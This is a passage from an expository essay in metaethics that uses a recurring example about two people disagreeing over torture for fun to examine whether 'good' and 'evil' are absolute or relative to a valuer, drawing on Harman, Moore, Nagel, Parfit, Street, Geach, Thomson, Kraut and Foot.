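# Whether "Good" and "Evil" Have a Non-Relative Meaning or Only a Meaning Relative to a Valuer

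## What it would mean for "good" to be relative to a valuer

Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims mean, whether any of them are true, and what would make them true. One of its oldest questions is whether claims that use words such as "good", "evil", "right" and "wrong" are true or false regardless of who is judging, or only relative to something else. For example, the claim that an act is evil may be true only relative to the speaker's desires, a society's standards or a purpose that the act defeats.

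Greek writers knew that customs differ from place to place, and Herodotus and Protagoras both seem to have endorsed some form of relativism. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes tied "good" to whatever a person desires. But relativism became a prominent topic only in the twentieth century, mainly because of anthropology, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004, revised 2026). In 1947, while the United Nations was debating universal human rights, the American Anthropological Association declared that moral values are relative to cultures and that nobody can show one culture's values to be better than another's. Many philosophers remain critical of relativism. Its best-known recent defenders include Gilbert Harman and David Wong.

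One example can illustrate all the positions. Ann says, "Torturing prisoners for fun is wrong." Bo, who approves of it, says, "It is not wrong." They agree about everything else, including how much the prisoners suffer, that the torturers do it for amusement, and that nobody learns anything useful from it. What has Ann said that Bo denies?

One possible answer is that Ann has left something out. Harman (1978), in *What Is Moral Relativism?*, compares "wrong" with "tall". George may be tall for a man but not for a basketball player, and it makes no sense to ask whether he is tall, period. Stojanovic, in *Relativism*, uses motion to make the same point. The Eiffel Tower is at rest relative to the building across the river but moving relative to the Sun. Such claims are relational, which means they are complete only when a listener can supply a further item. If "wrong" is relational, the missing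 item might be a standard, an end or a valuer (a being that desires, approves, endorses or holds standards). If "wrong" is absolute, Ann's sentence is complete without any such item.

### Diversity, truth and tolerance

People use the word "relativism" for at least three claims. The first is empirical and says that societies disagree about morality deeply and widely, and that the disagreements matter much more than the agreements. The second is that moral judgments are true or justified only relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of some group. The third is the moral claim that people should tolerate those who differ from them, which means leaving others alone when they act on moral judgments one rejects, at least where reasoning cannot settle the dispute.

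Suppose Ann's country condemns torture for fun and Bo's celebrates it. Nothing about moral truth follows from this difference alone. Bo's countrymen may be mistaken, just as two people who disagree about the age of the Earth cannot both be right. Philosophers who argue from such differences to relative truth usually add that no amount of evidence and good reasoning would bring the two countries to agree, and they give some reason to think that, if so, there is no further truth for either side to have missed.

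Some of the diversity is also shallower than it looks. Jack has a duty to pay George ten dollars and Mary has none, because only Jack borrowed money from him. Jack ought to drive on the left in England and Mary on the right in France. In both of these cases, which are Harman's, one principle (pay your debts, follow the local rule of the road) produces different duties in different situations, and someone who thinks morality absolute can accept them without a qualm. Harman states what a deeper difference between two people would require. Applied to Ann and Bo, with the demand that one not torture prisoners for fun, there are four conditions:

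1. Ann is subject to the demand.
2. Bo is not.
3. Bo is subject to some moral demands.
4. No further demand on both of them explains the difference, given their different situations.

The third condition is needed because infants, for example, may be subject to no moral demands at all, and that would not make morality relative. The fourth matters most. If Bo were exempt only because of an unusual excuse that would also have exempted Ann, the difference between them would be like the one between Jack and Mary.

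Relativism about moral truth does not imply tolerance either. If moral claims are true only relative to a moral framework (a set of values, standards or principles by which people judge acts), then "people ought to be tolerant" may be true relative to Ann's framework and false relative to Bo's, which might even require stamping out foreign ways of life. Tolerance also does not depend on relativism. Ann can think that Bo's country is wrong in a non-relative sense and still think that her own country should not interfere.

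Wong has tried to connect relativism to tolerance with an extra moral principle, roughly that we should not interfere with people unless we could justify the interference to them if they were rational and well informed. If relativism is true, no such justification will be available in more cases, so the principle will protect more people. But this is already a principle of tolerance. Relativism only makes it apply to more cases, and only for those who accept the principle. Psychologists have also found that people who accept relativism tend to be somewhat more tolerant, but this does not show that relativism logically implies tolerance.

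Relativism about truth is also weaker than many of its critics suppose. It implies that some moral claims are true relative to one set of norms and false relative to another, but Stojanovic points out that it does not imply this about every moral claim. A relativist may hold that there are limits on what can count as a moral framework, and that no framework within those limits permits torture for fun. Then Bo is wrong on every admissible framework, even though his whole country agrees with him. Such a relativist must explain where the limits come from and whether they are themselves relative, and Stojanovic thinks this may be the most pressing question relativists face.

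### Relative and subjective

A fact can be relative without being a matter of opinion. The philosopher Shelly Kagan illustrates this with diet in the chapter *Relativism*. Someone with a calcium shortage should eat plenty of dairy food, while someone who is lactose intolerant should avoid it. What a person should eat is therefore relative to that person. Yet there is a right answer for each of them, and a lactose-intolerant person who thinks that milk will do no harm is mistaken.

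"Objective" can mean simply that there are right and wrong answers. The rest of this report uses a stricter meaning: a fact is objective if nobody's attitudes or opinions make it true. Kagan contrasts chemistry with fashion. There are right answers about what is in fashion this year, but people's tastes make them right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* gives a neater example, which involves a single object. A diamond is made of carbon whatever anybody thinks, but its being worth $1,000 depends on us, since it would be worth more if everyone thought it was.

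Whether Ann's claim is relative and whether it is objective are separate questions, and any answer to one is compatible with any answer to the other. Richard Joyce makes this point in *Moral Objectivity and Moral Relativism*, a supplement to that Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. Height is relative, but thinking that someone is tall does not make them tall. Conversely, suppose that "wrong" meant "Caesar disapproves of it". The truth of Ann's claim would then depend on an attitude, so it would not be objective, but it would depend on the same attitude whoever was speaking. If Caesar disapproved of torture, Ann would be right and Bo would be wrong everywhere.

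A moral view can be both relative and objective. For example, a believer in caste may think that people of different castes have different basic duties, and that this is simply how the universe is. This believer is a relativist who takes the moral facts to be as objective as facts about carbon. When most people talk about relativism, they have in mind a view that is relative but not objective, in which wrongness varies from group to group and is determined by each group's attitudes.

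### Whose standard counts

If the truth of a moral claim depends on a standard, we need to know whose standard it is. Suppose Bo, a prison guard, acts on his opinion and tortures a prisoner for fun. Ann hears of it and says he acted wrongly.

According to agent relativism, whether an act is right depends on the standards of the person who does it. The philosopher David Lyons framed the view in terms of groups, and MIT OpenCourseWare's *My Notes on Lyons, "Ethical Relativism and the Problem of Incoherence"* (2009) gives his definition, on which an act is right if and only if it fits the norms of the agent's own group. If the norms of Bo's group allow what he did, he did nothing wrong, and Ann is mistaken, whatever her own standards are. Her standards would matter if she were the torturer, and then Bo would have to admit that she had acted wrongly, even though he would have enjoyed watching.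 Agent relativism thus gives one verdict on each act, at least if each agent has only one set of norms. It gives no single verdict on Ann's original sentence, which was about torturing prisoners in general and so amounts to a separate claim about each torturer.

In appraiser relativism, whether a moral judgment is valid depends on the person who judges. In Lyons's version, a judgment is valid if and only if it fits the norms of the judge's group. Suppose Ann judges that Bo acted wrongly, Bo judges that he did not, and each judgment fits the norms of the judge's own group. Both judgments are then valid, though they are opposite verdicts on the same act. This is why appraiser relativism, the more common of the two views, has drawn most of the suspicion that relativists contradict themselves.

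Both definitions can be restated for individuals. Bo's approval of torture is decisive if the standard is his own approval, but irrelevant if the standard is his society's norms and they condemn torture. The group versions also need an account of which group is Bo's. Kagan imagines someone who is an American, a Hindu and a member of the Mob, with three conflicting codes. He also asks whether a code covers a society's members wherever they go or whoever is on its territory. "When in Rome, do as the Romans do" suggests territory, but Kagan suspects that for basic moral principles most people have membership in mind. A society can have a code without being unanimous. Kagan compares Spanish grammar in Mexico, where wide agreement among speakers fixes the rules even though some speakers would dispute some of them.

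### Three kinds of "ought"

Ann's claim implies that Bo ought not to torture prisoners. People also use "ought" and "should" differently in different sentences, a distinction that goes back to Immanuel Kant, who argued that moral requirements apply to people regardless of what they want.

A hypothetical imperative is an "ought" that applies to a person only because of something the person wants. Philippa Foot gives an example in a 1972 essay, which Hauptli (2013) quotes at length in *Foot's "Morality As A System of Hypothetical Imperatives"*. We say that a traveller should take a certain train because we believe she wants to go home. If it turns out that she does not, we take the "should" back.

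"Bo ought not to torture prisoners" does not seem to work like that. Ann will not take the claim back if she learns that Bo enjoys torture and that torturing prisoners would not frustrate any of Bo's desires. An "ought" that applies to people whatever they want is called a categorical imperative.

But Foot noticed that many ordinary rules also apply to people whatever they want. Etiquette requires a third-person reply to a third-person invitation, even from a guest who thinks the rule is nonsense. The rules of a club or of chess are similar. A player who is bored with the game and moves a rook diagonally has still broken the rules. These institutional imperatives apply regardless of people's desires, but only according to some code. And the guest may be right that he has no reason to follow the rule. In Foot's phrase, considerations of etiquette lack any "automatic reason-giving force".

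Etiquette lacks normative authority, the power of a standard to give a person a real reason to act, beyond the fact that a rule applies to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normativity in Metaethics* makes a similar distinction. In chess there is a reason to castle early, but it lacks the genuine claim on our attention that loyalty to a friend seems to have.

So Ann might mean that Bo breaks a rule that covers him, as the guest does. She might instead mean that he has a real reason to stop, whatever he cares about. In that case the requirement would have what Finlay (2008), in *The Error in the Error Theory*, calls absolute authority, meaning that nobody could disregard it without being irrational, whatever they desired. Finlay himself takes a position in between, on which moral standards have authority but only for people with the right concerns. On this view, the prisoners'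 pain gives Ann a reason and may give Bo none.

A standard's authority over a person is a separate matter from what makes an act wrong. Suppose "wrong" is relational and means that an act violates a certain standard. Bo's act violates it whether or not he subscribes to it, so Ann can truly say that the act is wrong and that Bo's feelings have nothing to do with it. Whether Bo has any reason to care is still open. Someone might reply that this standard is the one everybody must obey. As Finlay notes, that "must" cannot just mean "must, according to the standard". It has to be an "ought" that isn't relative to any standard, so the reply brings back an absolute element in the claim that everybody must obey.

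### What Ann said, position by position

The main positions differ over the truth conditions of Ann's sentence (what the world must be like for it to be true) and over whether it has any. Contextualists think the claim someone makes with a moral sentence depends on the standards that apply in the context where they say it. Truth relativists think the claim is the same in every context, but its truth depends on the standard someone uses to assess it. Error theorists, most famously J. L. Mackie, think people who make moral claims are trying to state facts of a kind that does not exist. Expressivists think people use moral sentences to express attitudes or plans, not to describe facts.

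| Position | What Ann said |
|---|---|
| Non-relative goodness | Torturing prisoners for fun is wrong, whoever is judging. |
| Goodness of a kind or for a purpose | Torturing prisoners for fun falls short of what makes a good human being, or defeats some purpose. |
| Goodness relative to a valuer | Torturing prisoners for fun is contrary to what I, or some other valuer, desire or endorse. |
| Contextualism | Torturing prisoners for fun violates the standards in play where I am speaking. |
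| Truth relativism | Torturing prisoners for fun is wrong: the very thing Bo denies, true as assessed from her standards and perhaps false from his. |
| Error theory | Torturing prisoners for fun has a wrongness that binds everyone absolutely; nothing has that, so her claim is untrue. |
| Expressivism | Torturing prisoners for fun: down with it! |

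## The case that some things are good or evil whoever is judging

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true and that nobody's attitudes or opinions make them true. A believer in caste can accept this and still think that different people have different basic duties. Most well-known realists make the stronger claim that some things are good or bad, period, so Ann's sentence about torture is complete as it stands.

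### Moore on the meaning of "good"

The modern debate begins with G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903) and its open question argument. If "good" meant "what we desire to desire", then asking whether something we desire to desire is good would be like asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. Anyone who understood the words would know the answer. But people can understand the words and still wonder. Moore thought the same would happen with any other definition of "good", such as "pleasant", and he concluded that the word has no definition.

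Moore thinks "good" names a simple property, one with no parts. He compares it to yellow. We can explain what a horse is by describing its parts and how they fit together, but we can't explain yellow that way to someone who has never seen it. In the chapter *Hedonism*, Moore calls goodness a "unique and indefinable quality". He thinks people have believed that only pleasure is good mainly because they failed to distinguish this quality from pleasure.

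The argument has some force against Bo if he says that "good" means "what I approve of". Bo approves of torture, but he can still sensibly ask whether it is good. The argument is much weaker as a proof that goodness is a separate property. People could once wonder whether water was H2O, even though it was. Many later philosophers think goodness could likewise be identical to some natural property, even though nobody could discover this by reflecting on the word. A notion can also be indefinable and relational. "Earlier than" may have no definition in simpler terms, but nothing is earlier without being earlier than something. Peter Geach later objected that "good" does not work like "yellow", because what it takes to be good depends on the kind of thing in question.

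Moore thought that claims about what is good in itself cannot be proved. He called them intuitions, but he meant only that they are unprovable and did not claim that people have a special faculty for detecting goodness. His method was to consider a thing by itself and judge it. In the chapter *The Ideal*, he says he "cannot avoid thinking" that the consciousness of intense pain may be a great evil by itself.

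### "My own good"

Someone who thinks that goodness is always relative to a person might say that Ann's happiness is good for Ann, that Bo's is good for Bo, and that neither is good absolutely. Egoists go further and say that each person should treat his or her own happiness as the only good. Moore argues in *Hedonism* that this is a contradiction. His argument, applied to Ann, runs as follows:

1. A good thing can belong to Ann, and so can her possession of it, but its goodness cannot belong to her.
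2. So "this is Ann's own good" can only mean that it is good absolutely that Ann should have it.
3. If it is good absolutely that Ann should have it, everyone else has as much reason to aim at her having it as she does.
4. Egoists say of every person that his or her happiness is the sole good for that person. Given step 2, they are saying that each person's happiness is the only thing that is good absolutely.
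5. Many different things cannot each be the only good thing.

Henry Sidgwick, who had taught Moore, thought an egoist could escape by saying only that his own happiness is the ultimate rational end for him, not that it is part of "Universal Good". Moore replies that "for him" adds nothing. It might mean that the happiness will belong only to him, that it is the only thing he ought to aim at, that he desires it or thinks it good, or that it is fitting for him to aim at it. Moore argues that in every case the happiness is a rational end only if something is good absolutely, such as the egoist's having it.

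The problem is the move from step 1 to step 2. Goodness cannot belong to Ann in the way her shoes do, but "good for Ann" need not be about ownership. Shoes can fit Ann and not Bo, and that fit is a relation between the shoes and her feet, whoever owns them. "Good for Ann" could be relational in the same way, and philosophers do study it as a notion of its own. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, distinguishes three kinds of theory about what would be best for someone. It might be whatever would make the person's life happiest or whatever would best fulfil their desires, or there might be a list of things that are good for people whether or not they want them. We can ask which theory is right about Ann without asking whether the universe is better when her life goes well.

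Moore can still ask why something that is merely good for Ann gives her a reason. But he assumes that only the amount of absolute good an act produces can justify it, and egoists deny this. On their view, Ann has a reason to pursue her happiness because it is good for her, and Bo has the same kind of reason to pursue his. These reasons may conflict without contradiction, like those of two chess players who are each trying to win. So Moore has not refuted the egoist or shown that whatever is good for someone must be good absolutely.

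### Nagel on pain

A better case for absolute value would start from something plainly bad for the person who has it, then give reasons to think it is not bad only for that person. Thomas Nagel starts from pain in his 1979 lecture *The Limits of Objectivity*, published in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values.

Nagel distinguishes two kinds of reason. A reason is agent-relative if stating it in general form requires mentioning the person who has it. If everyone has a reason to want what is in their own interest, and something would help Jones and hurt Smith, then Jones has a reason to want it and Smith has a reason not to. A reason is agent-neutral if its general form can be stated without mentioning the person who has it. If anyone has a reason to want something because it would reduce the misery in the world, that reason is agent-neutral. Nagel thinks that both kinds are objective, since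 an outsider can recognise that Jones and Smith each have their reasons. Saying that pain is bad, period, means that it gives everyone an agent-neutral reason to want it to stop.

Nagel then asks what we would judge if we stepped back and looked at our own lives as some among many. If we concluded that pain is not bad at all, we could not even say that a person has a reason not to touch a hot stove. Nagel invites anyone tempted by this conclusion to look at such a person and try to withhold that judgment. He also finds it peculiar to conclude that pain is bad only for the sufferer, because he would then have to believe that he has a reason to take aspirin for his headache but that there is no reason for him to have an aspirin.

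Nagel's main example is a man severely burned in a fire, who lies in a hospital ward next to another victim who is groaning. The man says he understands why his own pain gives him a reason to take a painkiller, and why his neighbour's pain gives the neighbour a reason to take one. But he asks how the neighbour's pain can give him any reason to want the neighbour to have one. Nagel calls the question crazy. He holds that the neighbour's pain is just as awful as the man's own, and that this gives the man a reason to want the neighbour to have a painkiller too.

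Carlson (1990), in *Pain and the quantum leap to agent-neutral value*, argues that Nagel's conclusion doesn't follow. Everyone's pain may be equally awful, but this supports Nagel only if the awfulness is agent-neutral, and Carlson thinks Nagel gives no reason to believe that it is. If each pain is awful for the person who has it, then the awfulness of two equally awful pains consists of two relational facts, each about what is awful for one person.

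Nagel came closest to filling the gap in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He argues that a person in pain wants the pain to stop, and that the thought that it is *his* pain is not essential to that desire. Someone who had lost all idea of being a distinct person could still sense how bad the pain was. He concludes that when we consider the sufferer's reaction from outside, we should treat it as a judgment about the pain, not about what is reasonable for that one person to want. This is suggestive, but people often leave out one side of a relation without noticing. A child can think that the Eiffel Tower is standing still without thinking "relative to the ground", even though rest is always relative to something.

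Nagel thinks that we learn about value much as we learn about the physical world, by starting from how things appear, forming hypotheses and asking which is most reasonable. He does not claim that this gives a proof, but nothing in our experience logically guarantees that there is an external world either. Once we admit that agent-neutral badness is possible, he says, burn pains are such a clear candidate that the burden of proof falls on those who deny that they are bad in this way. Moral disagreement does not worry him much. People also disagreed bitterly about whether the Earth goes round the Sun, and he expects even more disagreement in ethics because so many people have an interest in the answer.

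### Parfit on agony

In *Rationality and Reasons* (2001), Derek Parfit argues for a related view, that facts give us reasons and desires do not. He imagines that he falsely believes his hotel is on fire. It may then be rational for him to jump into the canal, but he has no reason to jump, because there is no fire. He thinks that whatever makes an aim worth achieving gives us a reason both to want it and to pursue it, and that we would have that reason even if we didn't want to achieve the aim.

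Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, describes the argument that Parfit considers decisive. Parfit argues that we have reasons now to avoid future agony. Theories on which all reasons depend on our desires or similar attitudes cannot explain these reasons, he argues, because someone might not care now about what will happen later, so those theories are false. Sobel accepts that we have such reasons. A defender of desire-based theories can also accept this and reply that the desires a person will have during the agony give that person reasons now. And even if Parfit is right, each person's reason to avoid his or her own agony could be agent-relative.

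Parfit therefore needs a further claim. Delon, in *Strangers to ourselves*, quotes him as holding that all suffering is "both bad for the sufferer and impersonally bad". According to Janaway, in *Attitudes to suffering*, Parfit thinks we know such things by intuition. Deep disagreement threatens this view, because if careful people have opposite intuitions, it is unclear why we should trust either. Parfit predicts that they would mostly agree if they knew the non-moral facts, used the same concepts, understood the arguments and were free of distorting influences.

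The hard case for Parfit is Friedrich Nietzsche, who praised suffering. Parfit thinks that Nietzsche only tried to believe that suffering is not bad. On Delon's reading, Nietzsche held a coherent view on which an episode of suffering has value when it is part of a life of achievement that required overcoming resistance. If so, the value of suffering depends on what it is part of. Delon also argues that introspection is too unreliable to tell us that suffering is bad in itself. The Nietzschean view might redeem some of the suffering of people who grow through it, but it gives Bo very little support because his prisoners suffer for his amusement.

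### Enoch on deliberation

David Enoch tries to support realism without relying on any particular moral intuition. In *An Outline of an Argument for Robust Metanormative Realism* (2007), he starts from the way scientists and philosophers of mathematics defend belief in things nobody can see. We have good reason to believe in electrons, for example, because our best explanations need them. Enoch thinks we cannot deliberate without normative truths (truths about what we ought to do or have reason to do), even though we don't need them to explain anything.

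The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Enoch's 2011 book, *Taking Morality Seriously*, outlines his argument. When we deliberate, it feels as if we are trying to find the right answer, not just pick one, so deliberating commits us to believing that there are right answers. Creatures like us also could not rationally give up deliberating. If a belief is indispensable to such a project, Enoch concludes, we have reason to think it is true.

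Critics doubt that last step. Worsnip, in *Explanatory Indispensability and Deliberative Indispensability*, argues that the analogy with explanation fails, and McPherson and Plunkett, in *Deliberative indispensability and epistemic justification*, question whether Enoch has justified the belief at all. If electrons really explain a track in a cloud chamber, then electrons exist, but we might be unable to deliberate without believing in right answers even if there were none. Kelley, in *Zetetic Indispensability and Epistemic Justification*, tries to repair the argument by starting from what we need to inquire successfully, which ties it more closely to finding the truth.

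Another gap in the argument matters more for Ann and Bo. Deliberating may commit Bo to believing that there is a truth about what he should do, but it does not obviously commit him to believing that this truth doesn't depend on what he cares about, and still less to believing that torture is wrong. A lactose-intolerant person deciding what to eat also assumes that there is a right answer, and that answer is relative to the person.

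### Realism without an argument

Some realists think that all this effort is unnecessary. Dogramaci (2021), in *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?*, starts from the claim that it is wrong to torture a pig just for pleasure. He holds that this is wrong for everyone, whatever anyone says, thinks or wants. His view, which he calls minimal realism, is that moral truths are absolute, independent of our minds and easily known. It adds no theory about what moral facts are. He classes relativism and error theory as "revisionism", since accepting either means giving up something obvious. He does not include expressivism, which he thinks is consistent with minimal realism.

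Dogramaci offers no positive argument for these claims. He thinks they are plausible enough at the outset that only an extraordinarily powerful case could overturn them. This is a reasonable way to treat a claim that nearly everyone accepts, such as the claim that torturing a pig for fun is wrong. It is less clear that everyone also accepts that its wrongness is absolute. That is a theory about the obvious claim, and relativists will say that their own theory fits the claim just as well.

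### Street's Darwinian dilemma

The most discussed recent case against realism concerns how our moral beliefs could have come to match the moral facts. It comes from Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, and has these steps:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. Creatures that treated danger as a reason to approach it, or kinship as a reason to attack, left few descendants.
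2. Realists believe in truths about value that do not depend on anyone's attitudes. Either the selective pressures on our judgments had some relation to those truths or they had none.
3. If they had none, most of our judgments are probably false. Street compares us to someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat.
4. If there was a relation, realists have to say that our ancestors survived and reproduced better because they could grasp truths about value. Street calls this the tracking account.
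5. Biology has a better explanation. People who judged that they should care for their children left more descendants simply because they cared for their children, whether or not the judgment was true.
6. So realists must accept either that most of our judgments about value are probably false or a poor scientific hypothesis.

The influence in step 1 is indirect. Street thinks we inherited basic tendencies, such as feeling that a favour calls for a response, rather than beliefs, such as that one ought to return favours. Chimpanzees seem to share these tendencies. If we had evolved to be more like lions, males might feel that killing another male's offspring was called for, and our considered moral opinions would presumably be different too. Street admits that the evolutionary details are speculative.

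Street argues that we can't rely on careful thinking to correct for evolution's influence, because we can only test some of our values against others. If evolution has contaminated nearly all of them, the values we test with are contaminated too. Street prefers the explanation in step 5 partly because it needs no independent truths about value, and partly because it also covers values we now reject. For example, many people are inclined to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group, and it is hard to believe that our ancestors acquired this tendency by perceiving that outsiders deserve less.

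Some realists defend the tracking account directly. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to it fail. A common reply to Street, given in *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), is that her argument, if it works, also undermines realism about reasons for belief, and it is much harder to accept that what we have reason to believe depends on our attitudes.

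In *Darwin and Moral Realism*, Skarsaune proposes a relation that involves no tracking. Suppose that pleasure is usually good for the person who feels it and pain usually bad. Evolution made us enjoy food, sex and the welfare of our children, and partly through that enjoyment led us to value them. Then many of the things we came to value are good, because they are pleasant. Evolution produced both the value and the belief in it. If pleasure is not usually good and pain not usually bad, most of our beliefs about value are probably false, but Skarsaune thinks anyone should accept this, realist or not. Enoch gives a similar reply that assumes survival is good.

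This reply assumes a claim about value to explain how we could be right about value. Realists can answer that nobody could defend the reliability of eyesight without relying on some observations. The more serious limit is that Skarsaune's starting point is about what is good or bad *for* someone, which he says is different from being good or bad full stop. He gives realists a way to explain how Ann could know that torture is bad for the prisoners, but they would still need Nagel's step from there to a reason for everybody.

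Street also argues that the badness of pain depends on our attitudes. Suppose a drug makes a patient enjoy a sensation that used to be agonising. It is hard to believe that he still has the same reason to stop it. If we say instead that a sensation counts as pain only while the person dislikes it, Street thinks its badness still depends on an attitude. Skarsaune replies that Nagel and Parfit never denied this kind of dependence. They deny that our beliefs or judgments about value make pain bad. This distinction seems right. The prisoners' dislike may be part of what makes their sensations painful, but Bo's approval doesn't make those sensations any less painful.

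Dogramaci replies to step 3 that creatures with very different values might not have our concept of wrongness at all. The step seems threatening because we imagine many possible creatures with conflicting moral beliefs, most of which must be false. But on some theories of meaning, the right interpretation of a community is, within limits, the one that makes most of its beliefs true. Creatures who "approve" of infanticide may then be thinking something else, and they would not contradict us. Street had already considered a view on which two communities use "good" for different properties because their attitudes differ. She does not count this view as realism, because the communities would be talking past each other and neither could accuse the other of a mistake. Dogramaci insists that absolute, mind-independent realism survives, but his reply has the drawback that fewer people turn out to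 be wrong.

### The realist verdict on Ann and Bo

For Moore, Nagel and Parfit, Ann is right and Bo is mistaken, even if everyone agrees with Bo. The badness of pain is not enough to make torture wrong, since surgeons also cause pain and may be right to do so. But the only thing to weigh against the pain of torture for fun is the torturer's amusement. Bo can be mistaken without being inconsistent or wrong about any non-moral fact. Similarly, David Hume imagined a man who prefers the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger, and Nagel says this preference is unreasonable even though the man does not contradict himself. Nagel and Parfit would add that the prisoners' pain gives Bo a reason to stop even if nothing he cares about would lead him to see it.

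Dogramaci would agree that Ann is right. Whether Bo is mistaken would depend on what he means. If he is a neighbour or colleague who uses "wrong" as Ann does, he has said something false. If he comes from a community with radically different values, his word may express a different concept, and what he says could then be true without contradicting her.

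## Good of a kind and good for a purpose

Moore thought that a thing can simply be good, much as a lemon can simply be yellow. Geach, in *Good and Evil* (1956), argued that "good" is always incomplete without a noun, such as "knife" or "human act", so nothing is simply good or bad. But even if Geach is right that "good" needs a noun, it does not obviously need a valuer.

### Geach's test

Geach sorts adjectives by the inferences they allow. "This is a red car" splits into two claims, that the thing is red and that it is a car, so Geach calls "red" a predicative adjective. "This is a big flea" does not split in the same way. If it did, a big flea would be a big animal, since fleas are animals. Geach calls "big" an attributive adjective because what counts as big depends on the noun it describes.

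Peter Geach thinks "good" works like "big", in that its meaning depends on the noun it describes. Suppose Ann can see that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes can see that it is a car. Together they know that it is a red car. They could not learn that it is a good car in the same way, with one learning that it is good and the other that it is a car. Whether something is good can also change with the noun. A good burglar is a human being but may be a very bad one, and a good chess move is a human act but not necessarily a good one.

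If "good" and "bad" always work like this, "pleasure is good" and "pain is bad, period" have a problem that comes before the question of whether they are true. Adding "thing" or "event" does not help, because Geach thinks these nouns are too empty to supply a standard. Caesar's murder was bad for him as a living organism, but it suited his wish to be worshipped as a god, and it was a good or bad act by his murderers. Geach thinks it is senseless to ask whether it was a good or bad event.

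Geach thinks that once we know which noun "good" goes with, its meaning doesn't depend on people's tastes. Someone who cares nothing for cricket can learn what makes a good batting wicket, and someone who calls a man a good burglar is not recommending him. Some of Geach's contemporaries at Oxford objected that different traits make a knife good and a stomach good, so the constant element in "good" must be commendation. Geach replies by comparing "good" to "the square of". There is no single number by which we can multiply every number to get its square, but each number still has a definite square.

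So Geach would take Ann to mean that torturing prisoners for fun is a bad human act. He admits that this is the hard case for his view. We know what knives are for, but it is much less clear that "human act" implies a standard. Pigden, in *Geach on 'Good'*, gives the example of Cecil Rhodes, who thinks Captain Jamieson is a good man because of Jamieson's ruthless zeal for the British Empire. Someone who rejects imperialism will deny that Jamieson is good, and the meaning of "man" will not settle their disagreement.

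Bo might also ask why he should care that his act is a bad one of its kind. Geach thinks this is a fair question, and that the only relevant answer appeals to something Bo wants. A person may have no use for a knife, but everyone has to choose how to act, so Geach concludes that calling a way of acting bad must bear on everyone's desires. This does not follow, because a person who has to choose may not want a good option, as when a father playing chess with his small daughter looks for a bad move.

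### Thomson on ways of being good

"Good" can be used without a noun that names a kind. Hot lemonade may be good for someone with a sore throat, a brandy may taste good, and a person may be good at chess. In *Goodness and Advice*, Thomson (1999) therefore replaces Geach's claim with the broader claim that whatever is good is good in some way. When someone says "that's good", we do not know what they have said unless the way is clear from the context.

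Thomson argues that there is no such property as goodness, mainly by comparing St Francis with chocolate. St Francis was good because he was just and kind, and chocolate is good because it tastes good. If both had the property of goodness, we should be able to ask which had more of it, but Thomson thinks it makes no sense to ask whether St Francis was better than chocolate.

The example shows that we use "good" for different things in the two sentences. It is less effective against Moore, who could agree and ask instead whether the world gains more from one act of great kindness or from one person's enjoyment of a chocolate. That question does not sound like nonsense. Thomson would reply, "Better in what way?" and Moore would say that he has already answered. Neither can settle the dispute by appealing to how people use "good" in sentences like these.

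The ways of being good that Thomson distinguishes depend on people to different degrees. A good fountain pen serves the typical purposes of people who want fountain pens, so it must not leak or tear the paper. Those purposes set the standard, and an owner's fondness for a leaky pen does not make it a good one. Thomson thinks that even tasting good differs from being liked. She says that strawberry Kool-Aid does not taste good, though lots of people like its taste. Whether lemonade is good for Alfred depends on the condition of his throat and on whether he has an ulcer.

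### Kraut's case against absolute goodness

Richard Kraut agrees with Thomson that nothing is good, period, but does not think the phrase "good, period" is an abuse of language. Arpaly (2013), reviewing Kraut's book *Against Absolute Goodness*, explains that he compares absolute goodness to phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. The word "phlogiston" was meaningful, but there was no phlogiston, and chemists could explain burning better without it. Kraut thinks that "good for someone" and "good of a kind" can likewise serve every useful purpose that people have given to absolute goodness.

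Kraut's clearest case is pain. A pain is bad for the person who has it, and this is already a reason to avoid it. If it is also bad absolutely, it is bad in two ways, and Kraut cannot see what the second badness adds. He calls this the problem of double value.

Nagel would say that other people have a reason to help because the pain is bad, period, as well as bad for the sufferer. But Kraut can say that the burned man in Nagel's hospital ward has a reason to want his neighbour to get a painkiller because the pain is bad for the neighbour. Facts about what is good for one person can be reasons for another, as when we advise a friend to take a holiday because it would do her good. This brings Kraut close to Nagel, who meant by "bad, period" only that pain gives everyone a reason to want it to stop. Kraut accepts that people may call something good and mean only that there are reasons to bring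 it about, but he denies that there is a further property, goodness, that supplies those reasons.

Kraut also objects on ethical grounds. He imagines a mother who teaches her talented son mathematics because she thinks mathematical knowledge is good, period, without asking whether it is good for him or for anyone else. Kraut finds her chilly. Arpaly replies that we expect parents to care especially about their own children's good, and that the same woman does not seem chilly when she is just proving theorems. *How to Be a Friend of Absolute Goodness* also defends people who care about absolute value against the charge that this makes them impersonal.

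Arpaly raises a more serious problem. If "good for" means "contributes to flourishing", some things are good for crabgrass, but it hardly matters whether crabgrass flourishes, so we still need to know why it matters whether people do. A believer in absolute goodness can say that human flourishing is good and the flourishing of weeds is not. Kraut can say that there are reasons to promote one and not the other, but then "good for" does not explain the difference. Hurka (2020), in *Against 'Good For'/'Well-Being', for 'Simply Good'*, goes further, arguing that any useful notion of "good for" is either merely descriptive or reducible to "simply good".

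Kraut's "good for Ann" describes a relation to Ann, who is a valuer, but her valuing does not make the claim true. In an earlier book, *What Is Good and Why*, he holds that something is good for a person if it produces or forms part of flourishing, which consists in developing and using one's mental, social, emotional and physical powers. People can be wrong about what is good for them.

### Foot on natural goodness

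An oak values nothing, yet it can have good or bad roots. In *Natural Goodness* (2001), Philippa Foot built an account of morality on judgments like this one. She started from the work of her student Michael Thompson on sentences such as "the cat has four legs". Millum (2006), in *Natural Goodness and Natural Evil*, explains that such sentences describe a kind of creature and are not statistics. "Human beings have 32 teeth" is true even though most people have fewer. A judgment about a particular oak then goes as follows:

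1. Oaks have roots that draw nourishment from the soil.
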